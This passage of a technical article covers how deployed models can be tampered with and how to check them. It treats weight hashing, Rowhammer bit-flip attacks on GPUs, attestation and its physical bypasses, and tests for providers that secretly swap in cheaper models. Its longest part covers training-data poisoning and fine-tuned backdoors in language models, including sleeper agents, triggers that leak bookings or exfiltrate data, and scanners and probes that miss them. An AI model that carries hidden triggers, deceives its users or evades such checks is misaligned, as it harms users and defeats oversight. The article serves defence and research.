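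RAND's advice is mainly about preventing theft, so a company that follows it will still have some work to do on tampering. Theft only requires reading the weights, but tampering involves changing the weights, the training data or the code. The company should therefore control write access separately from read access, and take the same care with the training data, which many more people may be able to edit.

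## Checking the model that is actually running

A valid signature shows that a model's files matched the publisher's when somebody checked them. But the model that answers requests is a copy in memory, and it can differ from the files on disk. A customer of a hosted model like Claude has no files to check.

### The gap between time of check and time of use

Suppose the booking developer runs an open-weight model. A script checks that the weights file matches the expected hash, and the loading software opens the file 20 seconds later. If a malicious plugin replaces the file in between, the agent runs the attacker's model even though the check passed. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

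The script can avoid this gap between checking and loading by reading the file once, hashing that copy in memory and loading the same copy. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* describes a framework from Intel Labs meant to close this gap, but its sample code hashes the file and then has PyTorch read it from disk again. Unless the caller supplies the signers' keys, the sample also marks every model as verified without comparing its hash with anything.

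Reading the file once still leaves a smaller gap. Large models usually run on a graphics processor (GPU), which has its own memory. If the main processor hashes the weights and then sends them to the GPU, an attacker with access to the connection or to GPU memory could change them after the check.

### Hashing the weights on the GPU

*Sentry*, a system by Andrew Gan and Zahra Ghodsi of Purdue University, hashes the weights after they reach the GPU. It covers attackers who compromise the model hub, intercept the download or alter the files on the user's disk. Gan and Ghodsi also want to catch insiders, and cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's models. But they assume the machine doing the check is secure, and a single check at loading can't detect later changes.

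The GPU divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree. PyTorch scatters a model's layers around GPU memory, so the simplest version of Sentry first copies them into one continuous stretch. A better version hashes each layer where it is, which needs far less extra memory:

| Model | Weights | Size in memory | Extra memory if Sentry copies the layers | Extra memory if it hashes them in place |
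|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 60 million | 270 MB | 270 MB | 4 MB |
| BERT | 109 million | 538 MB | 538 MB | 4 MB |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 1,077 MB | 1,077 MB | 6 MB |
| VGG19 | 143 million | 1,077 MB | 1,077 MB | 6 MB |
| GPT2-XL | 1.6 billion | 8,623 MB | 8,623 MB | 54 MB |

Hashing GPT2-XL on the main processor took up to 26 seconds. The in-place method was 11 to 269 times faster, with the largest gain on GPT2-XL using the SHA3 hash function. The gains were smaller with SHA-256 because modern processors have special instructions for it. The comparison somewhat overstates the GPU's advantage, because the standard software hashed the model as one long sequence, although the test computer had 64 cores that could have shared the work of building a Merkle tree.

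A team can't compare Sentry's hash with an ordinary hash of the model file, because Sentry hashes the weights in a different arrangement. The publisher has to sign a hash made the same way as Sentry's. Even that hash won't match if the loading software compresses the weights as it loads them. The chat template isn't among the weights, so it needs a separate check.

GPT2-XL is small by current standards. For a 100-gigabyte model, Spoczynski and Melara claim in the Intel paper that a GPU can cut verification time from minutes to seconds. That is plausible if the storage is fast enough, since the connection they describe carries 32 gigabytes a second and would send the model to the GPU in about three seconds. However, their starting figure of minutes may be too high. They estimate that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, or roughly 36 to 72 seconds per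 100 gigabytes.

For a model that doesn't fit in GPU memory, the proposed framework would load one piece at a time, hash it and then free the memory. The system has to load each piece again to run the model, which reopens the gap between checking and running that the framework was supposed to close.

### How one flipped bit can ruin a network

An attacker may be able to change the weights in memory without write access to them. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges arranged in rows. Repeatedly reading one row can make charge leak from nearby rows and flip some of their bits, an effect called Rowhammer.

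*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on NVIDIA graphics cards. The attacker shares a GPU with the victim, as can happen when cloud customers take turns on one card. The attacker first finds a weak bit in their own memory, then frees that memory so that the victim's model occupies it. Hammering the neighbouring rows then flips that bit in the victim's weights.

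The damage depends on which bit flips. Many models store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction M. For ordinary values,

weight = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + M/1024)

The top bit of the exponent is worth 16, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, and turns 0.01 into about 655. A number that large can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes the weight by less than 0.1%.

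The researchers found eight bits they could flip on an A6000, a workstation card, and tried four of them on five image-recognition models. Two of the flips changed the top bit of a number's exponent. One of these cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other two flips changed a bit in the fraction and shifted accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

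These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each of which put the flip in a different weight. But the attacker didn't need much luck, since the average loss of accuracy passed 99% within eight attempts, or around five minutes at about 36 seconds an attempt.

If the same thing happened to the booking agent's model, it would probably start writing nonsense, and the developer would notice. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers used bit flips to plant backdoors, but that takes several well-chosen flips. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes a more flexible attack. It flips bits in the GPU's page tables, which control who can use each part of its memory, so that the attacker can read and write any part. The attacker could then edit the weights directly.

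### Error-correcting memory and repeated checks

Both attacks assumed that error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits alongside the data so the hardware can correct one flipped bit in a group and detect two. On the A6000, it takes up 6.5% of memory, and it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in Lin and colleagues' tests. They considered this overhead acceptable, and NVIDIA also recommended ECC.

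*GPUThor* (2026) showed that ECC is not enough on some cards. With ECC off, a more intense hammering pattern produced 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte. These included 387 cases of two flips in the same 16-byte group, which ECC can detect but not correct, and two cases of three flips, which it may miss altogether. One card, an A5000, accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

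Silent corruption was therefore rare, but an attacker doesn't need it to happen often. According to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, the attack gave an ordinary program full control of the host computer with ECC on. CyberInsider reports that even the detected errors made an A6000 reset about once every two hours.

NVIDIA published a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. The four affected cards are workstation models with GDDR6 memory. According to CyberInsider, NVIDIA replied that the same patterns produced no flips on the tested cards with GDDR6X or with HBM2e, which is common in data centres. Lin and colleagues had also found none on an A100, which uses HBM2e. But they warned that the A100 might resist only the patterns they tried, and that its built-in error correction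 could be hiding single flips.

Another defence is to hash the weights again while the model is running. Spoczynski and Melara give an example command that repeats the check every 30 seconds. If the first damaging flip came just after a check, the next check would catch it about 30 seconds later, and the developer could reload the model. ECC should also stay on, because it corrects most flips immediately.

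Repeated checks are weaker against someone who controls the machine. Such an attacker could restore the correct weights just before each check, or replace the program that does the checking.

### Models on phones

When a model runs on a phone, the attacker may be the phone's owner. Suppose the booking platform's app uses a small model on the customer's phone to check whether a photo shows a valid identity card. A customer who controls the phone's operating system could replace the model with one that accepts every photo, and remove any hash check from the app. A criminal could instead distribute a copy of the app that contains an altered model.

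The phone's app store and signing system help against the second attack because the criminal can't sign the copy with the platform's key. They may not cover a model that the app downloads after installation, so the app should check that model's signature itself. For the first attack, the platform shouldn't let the phone make the final decision. Its own server could check the photo again before the platform accepts an expensive booking.

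Research on defending phone models has concentrated instead on theft of intellectual property, such as copying the model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers on attacks and defences. Half of the defence papers concerned such theft, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers. About a third of the attack papers covered adversarial inputs, which trick a model into making mistakes, but none of the defence papers did. An earlier survey summarised in the paper found that common protections such as encrypted connections need too much computing power for microcontrollers, which are very small devices, but that secure boot, which checks software as the device starts, remains practical.

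### Trusted execution and remote attestation

If the owner or administrator of a machine might be the attacker, the check has to rely on something they can't easily alter. One option is a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on it, including the operating system and its administrators. Intel's version, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs inside a real one), whose memory the processor encrypts.

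Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what such an environment has loaded. Suppose the developer has fine-tuned a model on confidential support emails and wants to run it on a rented server without letting the cloud company read or change it:

1. The developer uploads the model in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key.
2. The processor starts the protected virtual machine and measures it by hashing its initial software.
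3. The developer sends a random number. The processor puts this number and the measurement in a report and signs it with a key that belongs to the hardware. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
4. The developer checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer and that the measurement matches the approved software.
5. If both are correct, the developer sends the decryption key over a connection that ends inside the protected machine. The approved software decrypts the model, compares its hash with the expected one and loads it.

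The GPU must be part of this arrangement, or the weights lose their protection when they leave the main processor. NVIDIA supports confidential computing on its Hopper and Blackwell data-centre chips. In 2025, Spoczynski and Melara still treated Intel's secure connection to GPUs as a future feature. Their framework can't offer tamper-proof verification without that connection.

Confidential computing slows language models fairly little, because most of the delay comes from encrypting data on the way to and from the GPU, and a model spends far more time on arithmetic. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu et al., 2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical requests and almost none for the largest models. Confidential computing also reduces flexibility, because NVIDIA's arrangement gives each protected machine at least one entire GPU. This is expensive for a small company,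 but it stops the attack in *GPUHammer*, since no other customer shares the card.

Attestation is much weaker against people who can open the computer. In 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that used a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The board for Battering RAM cost about $50, and the other two set-ups cost less than $1,000. The memory encryption on these machines always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, and WireTap and TEE.fail used the resulting patterns to recover the keys that sign attestation reports. TEE.fail worked on current DDR5 memory. Intel and AMD say their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

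An attacker with a stolen key can run any software on an unprotected machine and sign a report that describes the approved software. In the example, the developer would then send the decryption key to the attacker.

| Attacker | Does attestation help? |
|---|---|
| Someone who replaces the model file on disk | Yes, if the approved software checks the model's hash |
| A cloud administrator working remotely | Yes |
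| Another customer on the same server | Mostly, though flaws in the processor can weaken the isolation |
| A hacker who exploits a bug in the approved software | No |
| A technician who can attach equipment to the memory | Not reliably |
| A publisher who trained a backdoor into the model | No |

How much the physical attacks matter depends on who the developer is worried about. A large cloud company can keep most of its staff away from the machines, so attestation still protects the developer from nearly everyone. Attestation is weaker evidence that a model provider is honest, because the provider may own the computers and have unlimited time to attack them.

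### Testing a hosted model from outside

The booking developer can't use attestation if the API doesn't offer it. A provider could save money by serving a smaller model under the advertised name, or a compressed version of the same model. The developer can look for signs of this in the model's answers. Answers vary between runs even when nobody has changed the model, so one unexpected reply doesn't prove a substitution, and the developer has to compare many.

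Suppose the developer repeatedly asks a yes-or-no question. The genuine model returns "yes" 60% of the time, and a cheaper substitute 20% of the time. About 20 answers from each model are enough to detect this difference four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the substitute is a compressed copy that returns "yes" 50% of the time, the developer needs about 385 answers from each. In practice, a test combines small differences across many prompts.

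In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared whole answers instead of a single word. With an average of ten samples per prompt, their test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of changes, including compression. They also tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had released. A software bug or an undisclosed setting could have caused these differences, so they aren't proof of cheating.

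A provider that expects tests can make them much less effective. If it sends only a tenth of requests to the cheaper model in the yes-or-no example, the gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 4, and the developer needs about 2,400 answers from each source instead of 20. The provider could also recognise likely test questions and always send those to the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that tests based only on text had trouble with these tactics and with compressed models. Tests that use token probabilities are more sensitive, but many providers don't reveal them.

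All these tests need genuine answers for comparison. Anyone with enough computing power can get them for an open-weight model by running it. For Claude, the developer can only save today's API answers and compare them with next month's. This can reveal a later change of model, but not whether the original model was the one advertised. The developer should include some database commands among the test prompts, since a change in how often the model leaves out a condition matters more to the business than a change in style.

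### Fingerprints and proofs of inference

A provider can make checking easier by supplying evidence with each answer, such as an inference fingerprint. This is a compact record of the model's internal values during inference, which means running a trained model to get an answer.

TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues published in 2025, records the largest values in the model's last layer and compresses them to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker with the same weights runs the prompt and the answer through the model and compares the values, allowing for small rounding differences. This is much faster than generating the answer, because the checker already has the text and can process it all at once. In the developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

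A matching fingerprint shows that the claimed model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A dishonest provider could have a small model write the answer, then run the result once through the large model to get a valid fingerprint. This would cost the provider more than skipping the large model, but less than using it to write the answer. The checker also needs the model's weights, so an auditor with access to them could check Claude this way, but customers couldn't.

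A zero-knowledge proof of inference removes the need to share the weights. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the calculation used those weights, and anyone can check the proof. The customer no longer has to trust the hardware or compare samples.

Proving which model produced an answer can be slow. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, though the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, a booking agent that made five model calls for one cancellation could keep the customer waiting for over an hour. A provider could instead answer immediately and later prove a random sample of answers chosen by the customer, as long as the provider can't predict which ones the customer will choose.

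| Method | What the checker needs | What a successful check shows | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | Answers from a trusted copy | The two sources give similar answers | From about 20 answers to thousands |
| TOPLOC | The weights and the provider's fingerprints | The claimed model processed this text | One fast pass through the model |
| zkLLM | A published commitment to the weights | The calculation used the committed weights | Up to 15 minutes for 13 billion weights |
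| Attestation | The manufacturer's public key and the expected measurement | The machine loaded the approved software, if nobody has stolen its key | Usually under 7% slower |

The fingerprint and the proof also require the customer to know which weights or commitment to expect. A provider that wanted to serve a cheaper model from the start could publish a commitment to that model, and every proof would be valid. An independent evaluator could prevent this by testing the committed model and publishing the results beside the commitment. The customer would then know that the evaluator had tested the model answering requests.

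## Finding backdoors learned in training

An evaluator can vouch only for behaviour that appears in its tests, and a backdoor learned in training stays hidden until it is triggered. Signatures, hashes and attestation don't reveal it, because the backdoor is already in the weights when the publisher signs them.

Suppose the booking developer replaces Claude with an open-weight model that another company has fine-tuned for customer support. It works well for months. Then a customer's email happens to contain a certain phrase, and the model replies with a list of other people's bookings.

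Signing does help against later changes, such as a stranger's hostile fine-tune, as flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* points out. It also helps against direct edits to the weights. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes one such edit, in which Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos changed ten neurons in a model with eight billion weights. The resulting agent worked normally for three turns, then downloaded and ran an outside script when a server refused a connection.

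### How a trigger becomes tied to a behaviour

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps to improve its predictions of the training examples. If some of the examples pair a rare phrase with an unusual response, the model learns that pairing like any other pattern. Ordinary examples don't contain the phrase, so they do little to correct the association, and the model's answers to prompts without the phrase barely change.

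The trigger need not be a fixed phrase. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that need several triggers at once, and others that respond to a topic or a style of writing. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), researchers have spread a trigger over a whole conversation and built a backdoor that fine-tuning switches on. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) notes a shift towards triggers that blend in with legitimate input. On the booking platform, the trigger could be any polite email asking to move a wedding party to another weekend, which would look normal to anyone reading the log.

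### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

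The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per weight. The largest model was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

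The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when a text's tokens are hard to predict. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 for every model size, while 100 documents were not enough for any size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

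Gibberish is a narrow test, which Souly and colleagues chose partly because it is easy to measure before a model has learned to follow instructions. They also tried a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and one that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an already trained model, comply with harmful requests. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. In the harmful-request test, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

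These results don't establish that 250 web pages could make a commercial agent steal customer records. The largest model tested was small by current standards, and the researchers didn't test whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. It also points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting pages into the training set, not writing enough of them. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* treats it as an open question whether more sophisticated goals need more poisoned data.

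### Ten examples and under $100

Fine-tuning an existing model is much cheaper than poisoning a new one. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, described her own attempt to poison a model this way in a social-media post. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, a French news article, quotes her post. She started with a harmless change, training a model to write JavaScript names in snake_case instead of camelCase. This was very easy, and the model kept using snake_case even when she told it to use camelCase. She then planted a real backdoor.

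Ten training examples were enough to make the model's code reliably vulnerable to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Digital Trends gives the same figures and adds that larger models were easier to compromise.

Paxton-Fear's ten examples can't be compared directly with the 250 documents, because she controlled the fine-tuning and could choose how strongly the model learned from each example, whereas the 250 documents were mixed with billions of tokens of other text. Her position was closer to that of a company offering the booking developer a customised model. Mada reports a similar result in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. He fine-tuned a backdoor into five open-weight models of different designs, making each produce malicious code only in particular projects.

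Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. It also says that nobody can reliably detect backdoors planted this way, which makes the lack of evidence less reassuring.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, looks for backdoors in image classifiers. For each category, it searches for the smallest patch that would make the model assign any image to that category. If one category needs a much smaller patch than the rest, an attacker may have planted a backdoor to it. The method turns this difference into an anomaly score and flags any model that scores above 2. It assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on almost any image, and that the tester can list every category the model can output.

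Nobody can list every answer a language model could give, so Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, assume that the tester knows the attacker's goal, such as stopping the model from refusing harmful requests. They trained a few hundred backdoored models and tried to recover the triggers. GCG, a program that keeps changing a prompt until the model misbehaves, found ordinary jailbreaks but none of the triggers, as did a version that also tracked the model's internal signs of refusal. A third method, which measured how sharply each candidate token disturbed the weights involved in refusing, recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

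Trying thousands of tokens one at a time often found single-token triggers but also produced false leads. Many other tokens switched off refusals in the same models, and in one model, Qwen3-4B, the real trigger ranked only around the middle of the list. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that substitute words could set off a backdoor. In contrast, the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted rarely responded to similar-looking phrases. Their fine-tuning data included an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, which the model learned to refuse. This probably made the backdoor more precise, leaving less for a scanner to find.

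Hughes and colleagues go further and argue that defence is impossible unless the tester knows the attacker's goal. That is too strong, because a scanner from Microsoft has recovered some triggers without that information. But they are right that false alarms are a problem. Models contain countless harmless rules that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", and a scanner that flagged every such rule would be useless.

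### Searching for memorised poison

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and these can include the poisoned examples used to plant a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research on a scanner for open-weight models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains how it works. The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, looks for recurring fragments, and tests each as a possible trigger. It ranks the fragments by their effect on the model's output and on its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. This requires running the model but not retraining it.

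The scanner assumes that the model has memorised some of the poisoned examples and that the trigger is more or less fixed. In a test on six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. It offers no guarantee and could miss a trigger that depends on context.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption about memorisation. The researchers planted a backdoor that responded to an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter, then had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one text was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, which would not have triggered the backdoor.

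This case is hard for Microsoft's approach because the trigger was a tone rather than a phrase, so the scanner had no fixed fragment to find. A tester could generate far more text. At the same rate, 10,000 samples would contain about 20 related to the backdoor, though one hit in 512 gives only a very rough estimate. The tester would still have to recognise those 20. The researchers' own score, which uses the model's internal activity, ranked the Harry Potter question second among the 512 texts, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

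### Examining internal activations

A tester can also look at activations, the values a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. In 2024, Anthropic built "sleeper agents", models with deliberately planted backdoors, and then tried to catch them with a simple probe. The probe used the model's activations for pairs of opposite answers to a question, such as "yes" and "no" to whether it was doing something dangerous. If a is the list of activations for a new prompt, the score is

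score = w · a, where w = mean(a for "yes") − mean(a for "no")

A high probe score suggests that the model is about to misbehave. The probe reached an AUROC above 99% without using any knowledge of the trigger. This means that, given one triggered and one ordinary prompt chosen at random, it would score the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time.

Even a score this good can bring many false alarms for each real one, because triggers are rare. Suppose the booking developer sets a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary emails. If the agent reads 10,000 emails a month and one contains the trigger, the developer will get about 100 false alarms along with the real one. That may be tolerable if an alarm only sends the email to a person, but not if it shuts down the agent.

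The probe also depends on a model representing planned misbehaviour in much the same way whatever the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that this may not hold for another family of models, or for a backdoor whose maker trained it against a known probe. Hughes and colleagues had less success when they looked for changes in a related signal, the internal direction associated with refusal. In most of their models, the backdoored and clean versions were too similar to tell apart.

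*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines why detecting a trigger is easier than controlling its effects. The researchers used models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights in which a trigger switched English text to French or German. They used sparse autoencoders to break the models' activations down into simpler features. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but changing a feature that detected the trigger didn't necessarily stop the switch. Removing certain other features did stop it, and some could cause the switch without any trigger. The researchers already had the triggers, so the study provides evidence about how a backdoor works inside a model but doesn't test whether anyone could find an unknown one.

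### Comparing with a clean reference model

If a trustworthy version of the same model exists, a tester can compare the suspect model with it. Hughes and colleagues compared each backdoored model with one that had received the same fine-tuning without the poison. Accuracy barely differed on three standard tests, but on a fourth, TruthfulQA, the difference ranged from about −7.5 to +10 percentage points. They concluded that it is easy to tell these models are strange, even when the trigger is hard to find.

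The booking developer would rarely have such a good reference. The original base model is usually available, but fine-tuning without a backdoor also changes a model's answers, so a difference between the two models' answers is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove there is a backdoor.

### Testing behaviour

Testing how the model behaves is the simplest method and needs no access to the weights. It works only if the tester tries the trigger, or something close enough to set it off. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token phrases. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take more than 30 years.

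It is more practical to test situations where an attacker would want the model to misbehave. For the booking agent, these include refunds, requests for customer records, server errors and dates in the near future. Papailiopoulos's edited model would have failed a test that included a refused connection, but this kind of testing would almost certainly miss a trigger that only its maker knows.

### BadBone

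In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor for image models that activates only if the victim adapts the model to a new task by prompt learning and the attacker's trigger, a small white square, appears in the image. Prompt learning trains a border of pixels to add around every image and leaves the model's weights unchanged. To create the backdoor, the attacker alternates between learning such a border, as the victim would, and training the model to misbehave when the border and the trigger appear together.

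Before adaptation, the backdoored models put only 0.10% of images with the trigger into the attacker's category, the same as clean models. After adaptation, the figure was close to 99% in several tests. These figures are not directly comparable because the original task has 1,000 categories and the new tasks have ten. The original categories are equally common, so 0.10% is the share of images that belongs in each. A fairer comparison is between adapted clean and adapted backdoored models. For ResNet50, one of the models tested, the attacker's success rate was 12.44% with the clean model and 98.66% with the backdoored one.

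The researchers tried six published defences:

| Defence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a trigger for each category | Rated all six backdoored models clean |
| ABS | Stimulates neurons to find one that controls the answer | Rated all six clean |
| MNTD | Trains 50 classifiers to recognise backdoored models | At least 98% of the classifiers flagged the two BiT-M-RN50 models, but 2–40% flagged the four ResNets |
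| NAD | Retrains the model on clean images | The attack on ResNet50 still succeeded 99.10% of the time |
| CLP | Prunes parts of the network | Stopped the attack, but accuracy fell from 77.52% to 52.10% |
| D-BR | Tries to remove what the model learned from poisoned examples | Left the backdoor in place and cut accuracy to 13.94% |

The detection tests included no clean models, so MNTD's success with BiT-M-RN50 may only reflect a tendency to flag that design, whether or not the model has a backdoor. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) had already defeated ABS with a trigger that required both a yellow triangle and a red square. The attack worked because ABS assumes that a single neuron is responsible for a backdoor.

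Dormancy can't be the whole reason the three detectors failed. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes the failures to scanning while the backdoor was dormant, and Yang and colleagues offer a similar explanation. However, the researchers ran the detectors on models that had already been adapted, when the trigger alone was enough to set off the backdoor. A team therefore can't solve the problem just by scanning again after adaptation.

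Comparing the model with a clean one might have worked better. The backdoored ResNet50 scored 72.03% on its original task, against 76.15% for the official version. After adaptation, it scored 91.04% on ordinary images from the new task, against 51.58% for the official version. It did better there because the attacker had already trained it on similar images. Both gaps are large enough to notice, though a user might well take the second as a sign of a better model.

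BadBone works only if the victim uses prompt learning and follows the supplier's method of matching old categories to new ones. The attacker also needs a good idea of the victim's task. When the researchers prepared a backdoor with photographs of faces but the task was recognising animals and vehicles, the adapted model's accuracy was 11.50%, too low for anyone to use it. Help Net Security reports no known use of the attack outside the laboratory.

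### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that better scanners can't find every backdoor. In the paper's scenario, a client pays a dishonest company to train a classifier. The company can plant an "undetectable" backdoor, meaning that no efficient program can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer, which cryptographers widely believe but haven't proved.

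Their black-box result covers a tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers. The company takes any classifier f that answers 0 or 1 and turns it into a backdoored classifier g by adding a check for a digital signature. It treats one part of the input x as a message and another part as a signature:

g(x) = 1 − f(x) if the signature is valid for the message

g(x) = f(x) otherwise

The tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which f and g differ. The company has the private key, so it can flip the answer on any input by changing the input slightly. A tester who could read the network might notice the signature check, but still couldn't produce an input that passes it.

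The white-box result is stronger because it holds even when the tester sees all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network called random Fourier features. The network computes many waves of the form cos(w · x + b), with w chosen at random, and training only decides how much each wave counts. A dishonest company chooses each w so that adding a secret pattern s to the input shifts every wave by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every wave changes sign, and so does the total that decides the answer. To tell the chosen values from random ones, anyone who doesn't know s would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is related to the problems behind some newer encryption methods. The paper proves a similar result for another simple network, under a different assumption.

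The theorem rules out a scanner that could certify any model as clean, but neither result shows that ordinary attackers can plant undetectable backdoors in language models. The white-box proofs don't cover large language models trained in the usual way, and they require control of the random numbers used in training. Someone who publishes 250 poisoned web pages doesn't have that control.

In the white-box attack on random Fourier features, the company departs from the training procedure only when it chooses the random numbers. The attack would fail if those numbers came from a public source that the company couldn't influence, and if an auditor could replay the training. This is a good reason to record the random seed and its source.

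In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose the correct answer F is a linear function of the input. For any random r,

F(x) = F(x + r) − F(r)

To find the answer for an input x, the user picks a random value r, asks the suspect model about x + r and about r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each question looks random on its own, so a trigger in x never reaches the model in a recognisable form. The user repeats this with different values of r to reduce the effect of occasional errors. The method works only when the correct answer is given by a function with a simple, known structure, such as a linear function or a polynomial, and no such function is known for tasks like replying to a customer's email.

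### What a team can do when tests are inconclusive

#### Filter the data

A team that fine-tunes its own model can inspect the examples before training. Suppose an attacker has slipped ten poisoned examples into the team's 12,000 support emails. If the team reads 500 at random, it has only about a 35% chance of seeing any of the ten, so it is better to search all 12,000 with software for rare phrases and unusual replies. The team should also check who supplied each example, since one customer may have written all ten.

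Filtering training data can't catch everything. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) discusses a model that learned old-fashioned names for birds and then began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. Each training example was harmless, so a filter would have had nothing suspicious to remove.

#### Retrain

More training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps, and how fast it faded depended on how they had planted it. But Anthropic's sleeper agents kept their backdoors through safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training removed backdoors better, without requiring knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs a model's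 activations during training to bring out bad behaviour, then trains the model against it.

If the suspect behaviour came from another company's fine-tune, the developer can go back to the original publisher's model and fine-tune that on inspected data. This removes whatever the other company added, but not a backdoor in the base model. The developer should then test the model again, because fine-tuning can itself trigger a backdoor.

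#### Compare independent models

The developer could give each request to two models from different publishers and carry out a tool call only if both propose the same one. A backdoor in one model would then stop the action instead of causing it. This roughly doubles the cost, and the models will sometimes disagree even when neither has a backdoor. Both models may also have the same backdoor. Two companies that collect text from the same websites could pick up the same 250 documents, and two fine-tunes of one base model share any backdoor it contains.

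#### Limit permissions

Tight permissions work even if every test has missed the backdoor, but the developer must treat the model itself as a possible source of hostile instructions. David Kaplan, a researcher at the security company Origin, built a model that secretly sends data out through an email tool when the model is used for drug discovery. As he explains in *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, the attack needs no hostile web page or email, because the untrusted input is already in the weights.

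When applying Meta's rule of two to a downloaded model, the developer should therefore treat the agent as always having the first property, untrustworthy input, even in a session that handles no outside text. The agent should then not be able to both read customer records and send messages unless a person or separate software checks what it sends.
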